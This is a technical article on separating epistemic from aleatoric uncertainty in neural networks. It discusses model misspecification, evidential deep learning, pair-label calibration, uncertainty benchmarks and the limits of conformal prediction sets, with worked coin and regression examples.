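Neural networks are much more flexible than straight lines, but Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that they have a similar problem. Their argument starts from the bias–variance decomposition. Let f(x) be the true mean, f̂(x) the trained model's prediction and f̄(x) the average prediction over all the training sets and random seeds that could have occurred. Then

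expected squared error = noise variance + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + Var(f̂(x)).

The middle term is the squared bias, and it has two causes. Approximation error arises when even the best model in the family differs from the true function, as with the straight line. Estimation bias arises when training systematically produces a model different from the best one, usually because of a limited training set and regularization, which discourages complicated fits. Suppose the modeler fits y = cx², but a penalty shrinks c from 1 to 0.8. The family now contains the true function, but the prediction at x = 1 is too low by 0.2 and the learned noise variance is 0.018 instead of 0.01. An ensemble trained with the same penalty would not reveal the error, because all its members would shrink c in the same way.

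The variance also has two causes. Data uncertainty is the variation from drawing a different training set, and procedural uncertainty is the variation from random starting weights and the order of the training cases. Jiménez and colleagues add a fifth source, a change between the training and test distributions, but their argument mainly concerns the other four.

A deep ensemble measures only procedural uncertainty, because its members train on the same data and differ only in their seeds. It has no access to the bias, which ends up in the noise estimate instead. If a network learns its own noise variance, as in the method of Kendall and Gal, then the variance it learns at x tends to

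(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x),

where σ²(x) is the true noise variance. The network sees only how far outcomes fall from its predictions, and a consistent miss increases that distance just as noise does.

### What the experiments found

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated problem whose true mean and noise they knew. The mean is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), which oscillates more than seven times between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and then flattens out. The noise variance is x⁴, so there is almost no noise where the curve is hard to learn. The inputs also cluster toward 1, so few training points fall in that region.

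The ten networks trained as an ensemble smoothed over the oscillations on the left, predicted substantial noise where there was almost none, and made mostly similar predictions. The aleatoric estimate was therefore too high and the epistemic estimate too low in the region where epistemic uncertainty should have been highest.

To measure the missing variance, they drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. They call the resulting 200 predictions the reference distribution, and its variance includes both data and procedural uncertainty. With 100 training points per set, this variance averaged 0.041, compared with 0.007 for the deep ensemble. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

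They also tested seven other methods. The next table gives averages over the test inputs, with 500 training points. Its first column is the square root of the reported epistemic variance, so its units match those of the errors.

| Method | Epistemic uncertainty | Error of the mean prediction | Error of the noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.11 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.06 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
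| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.131 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| Variational inference | 0.09 | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Gaussian process | 0.09 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
| Evidential regression | 0.11 | 0.168 | 0.967 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.70 | 0.115 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.61 | 0.129 | 1.936 |

For six of the eight methods, the error of the mean prediction exceeds the reported epistemic uncertainty, though only barely for variational inference. The last two rows do not fit the claim that existing methods underestimate the variance, since their estimates are about six times the reference value. Jiménez and colleagues say these estimates are high because the methods failed to learn the function. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run is a poor test of exact Bayesian inference because it probably had not converged. Its noise estimate was off by 1.9, although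 the true standard deviation never exceeds 1.

They repeated the comparison on New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 training sets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on one-hundredth of the data gave an estimate of 0.0083, again closer to the procedural part than to the total.

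The taxi results support the claim about noise less strongly. The deep ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, almost equal to the reference value of 0.1218, although the gap was larger where the model was more biased. The reference value came from networks trained on all the trips, so any bias those networks shared would have inflated it too.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. That advice is reasonable for deep ensembles, but their results for the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo show it is not always safe for other methods.

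### The wrong shape of noise

A model can also get the mean and variance right and still be badly wrong. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, consider a car approaching a split in its lane. Human drivers steer left or right, but a network that assumes Gaussian noise predicts the average and steers between the lanes.

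Suppose half the drivers steer to −1 and half to +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting Gaussian has the correct mean, 0, and the correct variance, 1.01, so a variance-based estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is exact. But its density is highest at 0, where almost nobody steers, and its entropy is 2.05 bits, compared with −0.27 bits for the true distribution, so an entropy-based estimate is 2.3 bits too high.

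In a simulated problem of this kind, Cervera and colleagues trained a Bayesian network that assumed Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. Its epistemic uncertainty vanished within the range of the training data because the network had correctly learned the mean. Uncertainty should have remained about whether a Gaussian was suitable, but a posterior over the network's weights cannot represent it.

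### Classifiers that assume too much label noise

A classifier can output any list of class probabilities, so it doesn't have to assume a particular noise shape, but its prior can still be wrong about how noisy the labels are. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) examines how much one label changes a Bayesian classifier's predictions. If all lists of probabilities for C classes are equally credible beforehand, one observed label raises that class's expected probability to 2/(C + 1). With two classes this is 2/3, the same as the forecast after one head from the coin of unknown bias. With 100 classes it is only about 2%, even for an image in the training set. A real network's prior may imply more or less confidence than this, but practitioners often use the same prior whether the labels are noisy or not.

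Data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped or cropped copies of each image, can make the problem worse. Kapoor and colleagues show that, with K possible copies, the usual sampling method raises the likelihood of each copy to the power 1/K. These powers combine into one full observation if the copies are identical, but the original image counts as only 1/K of an observation if the network's predictions for the copies are unrelated.

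One remedy is tempering, which raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, with T below 1. This is equivalent to counting each label 1/T times. With 100 classes and T = 0.01, the expected probability of the observed class rises from 2% to 50.5%. On CIFAR-10, whose labels are quite clean, the standard classifier was most accurate at T = 0.001. Kapoor and colleagues' alternative, the noisy Dirichlet model, uses a prior that favors confident predictions on the training images, and it did about as well without tempering. When they added label noise, the best settings depended on how much they added.

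Tempering also reduces the epistemic estimate, because the posterior narrows as though there were more data. If the forecaster counts a single head from the coin of unknown bias as a hundred heads, her forecast rises from 2/3 to 0.99 and the standard deviation of her belief falls from 0.24 to 0.01. That forecast would be sensible if she knew that every coin was either two-headed or two-tailed, but it is far too confident for a coin that might be fair.

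Statisticians worried about misspecification usually lower the same power instead of raising it. Jewson describes methods that set it below 1 to widen the posterior and guard against overconfidence. So choosing the power requires knowing how the model is wrong.

### Whether large networks escape the problem

Kato, Tax and Loog (2022) argue in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* that misspecification can matter even for flexible modern networks. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can match practically any function, but they do not guarantee that training will find the right one, and the network may need an exponential number of hidden units. A common opposing view is that modern networks are flexible enough for misspecification not to matter, and Jiménez and colleagues accept that approximation error vanishes for such models.

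A larger network does not correct a noise distribution that is too restrictive. A Gaussian has one peak regardless of the size of the network that computes its mean, so the car still steers between the lanes. A larger network also does not correct the assumption that training cases are independent, which Cervera and colleagues point out is false for steering data from a short recorded drive.

The reply is strongest for classification, where Cervera and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the model class contains the true model. Even there, limited data cause errors that look like noise, as in the CIFAR-10 ensemble of Wimmer and colleagues.

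Flexible networks have an advantage over the straight line because their errors shrink with more data. In the simulated problem of Jiménez and colleagues, increasing the training set from 100 to 500 points reduced the deep ensemble's average error in estimating the mean from 0.147 to 0.100 and its error in estimating the noise from 0.235 to 0.122. The reply is therefore about right for unlimited data, but uncertainty estimates matter most when data are scarce.

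Kato and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which enlarging the model family reduces bias but increases variance. A larger family should help uncertainty estimates, because disagreement among an ensemble's members can reveal variance but not a bias they all share. However, epistemic collapse in large networks weakens this argument.

### Remedies and what they miss

A richer noise model directly fixes the problem with the car. Cervera and colleagues recommend normalizing flows, which pass a simple distribution through a learned, invertible transformation and can produce two peaks. Flows take more memory and computation and probably need more data, and their uncertainty is still arbitrary on inputs unlike the training data. Flows alone also don't remove bias. If a modeler kept the straight line and let a flow learn one noise shape for all inputs, the flow would reproduce the lopsided errors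 around the line, and the curve would still count as noise.

Another remedy is to average over several model classes. If the modeler considers both a line and a parabola, each observation multiplies the odds in favor of the parabola by about 3.1 on average, so a few dozen points are enough to choose it. But this works only because the parabola is one of the candidates. If every candidate is wrong, the posterior usually concentrates on the closest one, and the disagreement between them disappears again.

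The ordinary posterior favors parameter settings that predict well individually. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) propose a posterior that favors collections of settings whose averaged prediction is good. For the fair coin and a forecaster who allows only 0.3 and 0.7, it would give the two values equal weight and predict 1/2, the correct probability. They also tested a regression whose true coefficient was randomly 2 or −2. Their method kept both values and predicted better than a generalized Bayesian posterior, which settles on one compromise value.

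The method improves the forecast, but it can count noise as epistemic uncertainty. With equal weights on 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.119 bits, even though the forecaster predicts the true probability, 0.5, and has no epistemic uncertainty about it. Averaging also can't always recover the truth. Any average of straight-line models has a straight-line mean, so the prediction for the parabola would still be wrong somewhere. McLatchie and colleagues promise calibrated predictions only when some average of the models reproduces the true distribution.

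A difference between the two posteriors can at least be a sign that the model is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the spread of their predictions, which is similar if the model is right and very different in the paper's misspecified example. Detection is harder when the model has many parameters, which is a serious limitation for neural networks.

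For problems with almost no noise, *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024) builds an ensemble from parameter settings that are each optimal for one training point. The ensemble's spread expresses the model's error as parameter uncertainty and gives informative worst-case bounds on predictions. The method relies on the noise being so small that prediction errors must come from the model.

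Widening the posterior with a power below 1 is less useful here. If the straight-line experiment were repeated with new data, the fitted value at x = 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.0074, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.0063. A power of 0.72 corrects this but makes the posterior too wide at x = 0, where its width was already right. Jewson notes that a single power cannot in general correct every parameter. Both standard deviations are also far smaller than the error of 0.67, because they measure uncertainty about the best line, not its distance from the truth. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) likewise finds that generalized Bayesian methods do not solve every problem caused by misspecification.

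The remaining option is to check predictions on held-out data, which Jiménez and colleagues recommend for assessing bias. The check has to be local. The straight line's squared error on new data averages 0.099 over all inputs, exactly as the model predicts, so the line passes a global check. But near x = 1 the outcomes average about 0.67 above the line, and a hundred held-out cases there would be enough to estimate that gap with a standard error of about 0.01. A plot of the errors makes the gap obvious when there is only one input. The taxi data have 14 inputs, so few trips are close matches, and an error that depends on a combination of inputs the modeler didn't think to group by can still be mistaken for noise.

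## What it takes to check the split

Held-out data can expose a biased forecast, but an epistemic estimate is harder to check because it describes how far the true probability may lie from the forecast, and we observe only outcomes.

Suppose one mint makes only fair coins, and another makes coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The coins look alike, so a forecaster who knows only which mint a coin came from gives heads a probability of 1/2 in either case. She has no epistemic uncertainty about a coin from the first mint and 0.279 bits about a coin from the second.

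Now someone tosses a million coins from each mint, once each. Every toss lands heads with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the two sets of results have the same probability distribution and no statistical test can distinguish them. The expected log loss depends only on the averaged forecast, so it is 1 bit whether the forecast of 1/2 comes from knowing that the coin is fair or from not knowing its bias.

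Much of the data in machine learning has one label for each input, such as a photograph or a patient. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, note that one observation at an input is in principle not enough to estimate a probability there. Learning algorithms therefore assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities. If that assumption is wrong, an epistemic estimate that relies on it can be wrong too.

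### Training a network to report its own ignorance

In evidential deep learning, a single network outputs a second-order distribution directly, and researchers rely on the loss to give it the right spread. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, list 16 such methods and sort them by where the averaging takes place.

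Six of the methods average the second-order distribution and then score the averaged forecast. A spike at 1/2 and a uniform distribution both have a mean of 1/2, so both give a loss of 1 bit per coin toss, and the labels provide no information about the spread. The spread depends instead on the penalty the designer adds to the loss.

The other ten score every candidate distribution and then average the scores. With log loss, the spike at 1/2 still has a loss of 1 bit, but the uniform distribution has a loss of ∫₀¹ −log₂ α dα = 1.44 bits, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The spike therefore has the lower loss even for coins from the second mint. Bengs and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the best distribution under the usual losses is always a spike, no matter how little data there is. For a coin, the spike is at the observed frequency of heads, so after a single toss that lands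 heads, it puts all the probability on a coin that always lands heads.

The common remedy is to add, for every training example, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. For a coin that landed heads in a share f of its tosses, log loss in nats then gives the density

q(α) ∝ α^(f/λ) · (1 − α)^((1−f)/λ).

The number of tosses does not appear in this formula. With λ = 0.01 and heads on half the tosses, the result is the belief a Bayesian would hold after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, whether the data contain ten tosses or ten million.

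Bengs and colleagues require the reported uncertainty to fall on average as data accumulate and to vanish in the limit. They prove that a small enough λ violates the first requirement and a large enough λ violates the second. Their bounds leave open whether some λ in between could meet both, but the formula rules this out for log loss, because no fixed λ lets the distribution narrow to a point. Setting λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses would give the exact posterior, but Bengs and colleagues object that the designer would then control the uncertainty from outside.

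In their simulation the distribution does narrow, apparently because the penalty counts only once for the whole data set, but λ still determines how fast. For a coin with a 5% chance of heads, the entropy of the distribution is 4.85 bits after 1,000 tosses with λ = 0.1, 10,000 with λ = 1 and 100,000 with λ = 10. Entropy ranges from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for the uniform distribution.

A cleverer loss would not help. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any loss could make it best for a learner to report its actual belief, and conclude that there seems to be none. A short argument shows why. If the learner believes Q, with average forecast p̄, and reports R, its expected loss is

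Σ p̄(y) · L(R, y), summed over the outcomes y.

The expected loss depends on the belief Q only through its average. The spike at 1/2 and the uniform belief have the same average, so the same reports are best for both. No loss can therefore make the honest report uniquely best for both beliefs.

The paper also states a stronger theorem, that under certain conditions an honest report does not even tie for best. This seems too strong, because with two outcomes the squared error of the averaged forecast meets one of the sets of conditions, yet an honest report ties with many others for best.

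Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to a missing level in the data. To learn a distribution over probabilities, one would want a sample of probabilities, but the true probability at a given input is a constant. They infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior.

In evidential deep learning, the size of the reported uncertainty therefore has no clear meaning. Jürgens and colleagues argue that a frequentist estimate should match a reference distribution, meaning how the prediction would vary across repeated training sets, and conclude that existing methods do not achieve this. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, add that the estimates can stay above zero even with infinite data, as the coin formula also implies. They think the methods are better understood as detectors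 of unfamiliar inputs, which can work well in practice despite poor uncertainty estimates. Detection only requires the estimate to rank inputs correctly, so the theoretical objections do not rule it out.

### Two tosses of the same coin

Tossing each coin twice separates the two mints. A fair coin lands heads both times with probability 1/4. For a coin from the second mint, the probability is the average of α², which is ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3. In general,

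P(two heads) = E[α²] = P(heads)² + Var(α),

so the epistemic variance is the probability of two heads minus the square of the probability of one. The probability that the tosses differ is 2E[α(1 − α)], or twice the aleatoric variance. Both parts of the variance split therefore become frequencies that anyone can count.

| Coins | Two heads | Tosses differ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
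|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Biases uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

Tossing each of 100 coins twice is usually enough to tell the mints apart. The two tosses agree for 1/2 of the coins from the first mint and 2/3 from the second, a gap of more than three standard errors. Smaller epistemic uncertainty takes more pairs of tosses to detect. If half the coins had a 0.4 probability of heads and half had 0.6, the tosses would agree 52% of the time, and it would take about 2,500 pairs for the gap between 52% and 50% to reach two standard errors.

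In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) train a model to give a probability for each combination of two labels for the same input, rather than for each single label. Average log loss on the pair is lowest when these probabilities are right, which removes the incentive problem. The pair prediction also shows how the forecast for one label would change if the model saw the other. After one head, the predicted probability of another would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 for a coin from the second mint but stay at 1/2 for a fair coin.

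The guarantee that pairs can give follows from the same identity. If the predicted pair frequencies match the actual ones across all inputs with the same pair prediction, the epistemic variance equals the variance of the true probabilities among those inputs. When that variance is 0.0025, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most one in sixteen of those inputs has a true probability more than 0.2 away from the forecast.

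This also answers the objection about the missing level. Each coin has only one bias, but bias varies across the coins in a group, and that variation is a fact about the world. The guarantee doesn't require an exact posterior or a correct model, and we can test it on held-out pairs. But it is an average over the group, like the marginal coverage of conformal prediction, and it no longer holds when new inputs come from a different source.

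Two labels do not determine the mutual information, though. The entropy of a coin with bias α is at least 4α(1 − α) bits and at most about 0.109 bits more. For the second mint, the pair frequencies therefore put the conditional entropy between 0.667 and 0.776 bits and the mutual information between 0.224 and 0.333 bits. A third mint that made equal numbers of coins with biases of 0.211 and 0.789 would produce the same pair frequencies, but its mutual information would be 0.256 bits, compared with 0.279 for the second mint.

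More labels per input narrow this range. With k labels, the frequencies determine the averages of α, α², …, αᵏ, and a polynomial of degree k in α can approximate the entropy as closely as desired if k is large enough. Ahdritz and colleagues (2025) develop this extension in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. In the example, a third toss would not help, because both sets of biases are symmetric around 1/2. Four tosses would give two heads and two tails for 1/5 of the second mint's coins and 1/6 of the third's. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes roughly 600 coins.

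The labels have to be independent draws for the same input. If one annotator copies another, their labels always agree, so a fair coin looks like one of the trick coins and aleatoric uncertainty is mistaken for epistemic. Pairing labels from two similar but different inputs causes the opposite error. Someone who paired tosses of different coins from the second mint would see two heads 1/4 of the time and conclude that all the coins were fair.

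Independent repeats are easy to get from a simulator or from several people labeling the same text, and some conformal methods also need them. Whether a patient survives an operation can be observed only once, so even a hospital with millions of records has only one outcome for each patient.

### Benchmarks with and without known answers

Most benchmarks lack true values for the two kinds of uncertainty, so they use indirect checks. One is the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, which is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

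Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) compared many image classification methods in this way. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) cites their result as a correlation of at least 0.78 across nineteen methods. For segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image, Kahl and colleagues (2024) built a test framework called ValUES. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary of its results, separation of the two kinds of uncertainty on simulated data did not consistently carry over to real data, and measures of epistemic uncertainty could also pick up disagreement between annotators.

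Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be highly correlated even when the split is correct. Suppose a forecaster estimates the average temperature at several weather stations from ten independent readings at each. If she knows a station's noise variance σ² and starts with a broad prior, her epistemic variance there is σ²/10. Noisier stations therefore have more of both kinds of uncertainty, and the correct rank correlation between the two is 1.

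Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built problems with known answers in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, so they didn't have to guess the right correlation. They took the inputs of 13 real data sets, drew a function at random from a known prior, and added noise of known size to generate the outcomes. They could then calculate the correct posterior for each training set. Combining the 13 data sets with three kinds of prior, four patterns of noise and two ways of covering the inputs gave 312 tasks, and they ran each with ten random seeds.

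Their main target for epistemic uncertainty includes the model's own error. With squared loss it is

posterior variance + (posterior mean − model's prediction)²,

where the posterior is the correct one. If the data support a mean temperature of 18 degrees with a variance of 2, and the model predicts 20, its epistemic uncertainty is 2 + 4 = 6.

Across the 17 methods tested, the rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and with the true noise variance from 0.42 to 0.86. Every method tracked the posterior variance better than the full epistemic target, which fits the argument of Jiménez and colleagues that epistemic estimates miss bias. The two worst methods were a network that learns to predict its own excess error and an evidential network, so even the evidential network's ranking was poor here.

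The two best methods use Gaussian processes. One of them, SNGP-Het, puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network and constrains the network so that inputs far apart stay far apart in its internal features. Without this constraint, a network can give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, and nothing computed from those features can distinguish the two. Adding the constraint to four other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network raised their correlation with the full target by 0.10 to 0.11. It made no difference for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, whose estimates come from disagreement between models.

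The true posterior variance and the true noise had an average correlation of 0.42, so uncorrelated estimates of the two would have been wrong. Wizgall and colleagues therefore subtract the true correlation from the estimated one and call the difference excess entanglement. The table gives it for both definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Correlation between the estimates | Excess, full target | Excess, posterior variance |
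|---|---|---|---|
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost-NIG) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The deep ensemble's epistemic and aleatoric estimates are less correlated with each other than those of the two Gaussian-process methods in the first two rows, but the Gaussian-process methods came closest to the true values of both kinds of uncertainty, so low correlation is a poor guide to accuracy. A correlation of 1.00 is more informative, because it means one estimate adds nothing to the ranking given by the other.

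The benchmark covers only regression, and its true values depend on the chosen priors, although the methods' order was fairly stable across priors. It also scores only the ranking of the uncertainty estimates, not their size, so a method that reported a tenth of the correct uncertainty everywhere would get a perfect score.

### Training the two estimates on different targets

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) gives each estimate its own source of information. Its models first predict attributes a person can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predict the final label from those attributes. Five small output networks, or heads, predict each attribute, and the variance of their predictions is the epistemic estimate. A separate head learns to predict how much human annotators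 disagree, and its output is the aleatoric estimate.

On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate of the smallest version had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for a deep ensemble. On texts labeled for emotions, the figures were only 0.18 and 0.11. The gain was smaller for the epistemic estimate, whose correlation with prediction errors on the reviews was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble. Accuracy was three percentage points lower than the ensemble's. The ensemble did not learn from the disagreement between annotators, so the comparison mainly shows the value of having several labels per input.

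*Structural Separation* trains both estimates directly, using one head to predict the entropy of the annotators' labels and another to predict the size of the model's errors. The two heads share no trainable parameters. Across five text data sets, the correlation between the estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Training also penalized correlation between the estimates. Without that penalty, the correlation was 0.12 to 0.23 on the one data set where Mukherjee and colleagues report it, so most of the reduction there came from the separate training.

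On three of the data sets, the aleatoric estimate correlated with the measured ambiguity at 0.68 to 0.74, but it had been trained to predict that quantity there. On two sets of questions whose answer distributions come from text statistics, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.42, about twice those of deep ensembles. The paper is inconsistent about whether the head that produces the estimate was trained on that target too.

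The epistemic head is harder to justify. Its target is the distance between the predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1. A perfect forecast of 1/2 for a fair coin is off by 1/2 on every toss, while a perfect forecast of 0.9 for a biased coin is off by 0.18 on average. A head trained on these errors would output higher epistemic uncertainty for the fair coin, even though the model has nothing left to learn about either coin. The original problem remains because a single label can't show whether an error came from chance or from ignorance.

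Mukherjee and colleagues offer evidence that their estimates are useful. On the most ambiguous questions, a deep ensemble's score for detecting errors fell to 0.53, barely above the chance level of 0.5, while their head scored 0.65. This supports using the head to detect errors, which is what it was trained to do.

They also sorted 500 questions into four groups according to whether each estimate was high or low. Their groups held between 118 and 136 questions each, compared with 52 to 198 for a standard method. But splitting two columns of random numbers near their middles would also give four nearly equal groups. They point out that accuracy followed the expected order across the groups, highest for ambiguous questions with low epistemic uncertainty and lowest where both estimates were high. The standard method's groups followed the same order.

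Data sets with several annotators per text allow a stronger test. Researchers could take the texts for which an ensemble gives an attribute the same average probability and variance, then count how often two randomly chosen annotators both mark it as present. If the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.04, both should do so for 29% of the texts. A rate of 25% would mean that the ensemble's models disagree about texts whose true probabilities are all close to 0.5.

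## What the size of a conformal prediction set measures

Standard conformal prediction does not produce an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that anyone could check. Many users still take a large prediction set as a sign that the model is uncertain about that input, and researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty the size reflects.

### One score for noise and error

Write an outcome as y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true mean and ε is noise. If a model predicts f̂(x), its error is δ(x) = f(x) − f̂(x), and the usual conformity score is

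|y − f̂(x)| = |ε + δ(x)|.

The noise is aleatoric and the model's error is epistemic, but the score depends only on their sum, and the threshold depends only on the scores. According to Dewolf, this is why conformal prediction cannot separate the two sources of uncertainty.

In Dewolf's example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each uniform from 0 to 1, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The model predicts x₁ and ignores x₂, so its error is x₂. With a large calibration set, the 90% threshold is about 1.90. Dewolf derives the exact distribution of the scores and points out that many other combinations of noise and error would produce the same distribution.

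We can get another combination of model error and noise by not recording x₂. The true mean given x₁ alone is x₁ + 1/2, so the model's error is 1/2 everywhere, and the variation in x₂ counts as noise. The scores, threshold and intervals are the same in both cases, and the mean squared score is 1.33, but model error accounts for 0.33 of it when x₂ is an input and 0.25 when it is not.

Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, add that the threshold comes from scores pooled over all inputs, so the interval at any one input is affected by noise and error at the others. They conclude that a conformal interval reflects both kinds of uncertainty globally, not input by input. The exception is when the noise has the same distribution everywhere and the model's error is constant, because every input then needs an interval of the same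 width.

If only the noise varies, they suggest dividing each score by an estimate of the local noise, so that intervals are wider where outcomes are noisier. They assume the scaled scores have the same distribution at every input, which is true only if the model's error is zero or proportional to the noise. Suppose a temperature forecast is always 1 degree too low, half the days are calm and half are stormy, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 4 degrees on stormy days. The forecast's error is then 1 standard deviation of the noise on calm days and 0.25 on stormy days. A single threshold set for 90% coverage overall covers about 85% of outcomes on calm days and 95% on stormy days.

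### Three photographs

Classifiers have the same problem. With a threshold of 0.70, the earlier classifier's prediction set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. The table shows its probabilities for three photographs, in the order cat, dog, fox.

| Photograph | True probabilities | Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal, like many in the training data | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | {cat, dog} |
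| Hairless cat, unlike the training data | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | {cat, dog} |
| Cat with a clipped coat, unlike the training data | 1, 0, 0 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | {dog} |

Both photographs get the same set, although the uncertainty is aleatoric for the blurred animal and epistemic for the hairless cat. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble might distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, but the conformity score uses only the members' averaged probabilities.

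The third photograph is the most worrying because the model is wrong about it, yet the prediction set contains only one label. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes set size as varying with a heuristic notion of uncertainty built into the model, such as the probabilities a classifier outputs. If those probabilities are overconfident, the set is too small. This doesn't violate a 90% guarantee, which allows one miss in ten, even if all the misses fall on unfamiliar photographs. If such photographs become more common after calibration, average coverage can fall too.

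The size of a set also depends on the calibration photographs. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* that the threshold is low when the calibration scores cluster near zero, so most inputs get a single label. Ambiguous labels or poor generalization spread the scores out and raise the threshold. If harder calibration photographs had raised our threshold to 0.96, the blurred animal would have received all three labels, even with the same photograph and model.

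With a threshold of 0.45, the blurred animal would have received an empty set, because no class reaches a probability of 0.55. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, note that this score can produce empty sets, the smallest possible, for highly uncertain inputs.

### A curve without noise

When the straight line is fitted to y = x² without noise, all the uncertainty is epistemic. If x is again uniform from −1 to 1, the best line is still flat at 1/3, and the score is |x² − 1/3|. With plenty of calibration data, the 90% threshold is the score at |x| = 0.9, which is 0.81 − 0.333 = 0.477.

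The interval therefore runs from −0.143 to 0.81 at every input. It contains the outcome if and only if |x| is at most 0.9. Average coverage is exactly the nominal 90%, even though there is no noise. The interval is just as wide at x = 0.577, where the line is exactly right, as at x = 1, where it is off by 0.67. More calibration data would estimate the threshold more precisely but would not reduce it.

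Now suppose that y does not depend on x, and each outcome is 1/3 plus an error drawn at random from the flat line's earlier errors. The flat line is now the true mean, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. The scores have the same distribution as before, so the intervals are identical at every coverage level, but the 90% intervals now cover 90% of the outcomes at each x. We can't distinguish the two cases by the width of the intervals, but we could by plotting the errors against x.

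### The limit on conditional coverage

A sailor or a patient would want a method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input. No useful method can do this without assumptions about the data when the inputs are continuous, so that each exact input has zero probability of recurring.

To see why, suppose a method has this guarantee for every possible distribution. Around any input x, we can choose a region so small that only one case in a billion falls inside. If the method uses a thousand labeled cases, the chance that any of them falls in the region is about one in a million. We can therefore change the outcomes in the region to any value we like, and the method will almost certainly receive the same data and return the same set at x. But the guarantee also applies to the changed outcomes, so the set must contain the new value about 90% of the time, and the approximation becomes exact as the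 region shrinks.

The same argument applies to every possible value. A classifier with K classes must therefore return at least 0.9K labels on average at almost every input, and a method for predicting real numbers must return sets of infinite expected length. Even a useless method can meet the guarantee, by returning the set of all possible outcomes nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise.

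A weaker guarantee is possible for groups of inputs chosen in advance if each group has its own threshold. For the noise-free curve, we could use one threshold for |x| up to 0.9 and another beyond it. The half-widths would be about 0.333 and 0.647, so the interval would be wider where the line fits worse. But the outer group's interval would still miss every outcome with |x| above 0.99. Smaller groups reduce this problem but leave fewer calibration cases for each threshold.

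### Total or mainly aleatoric

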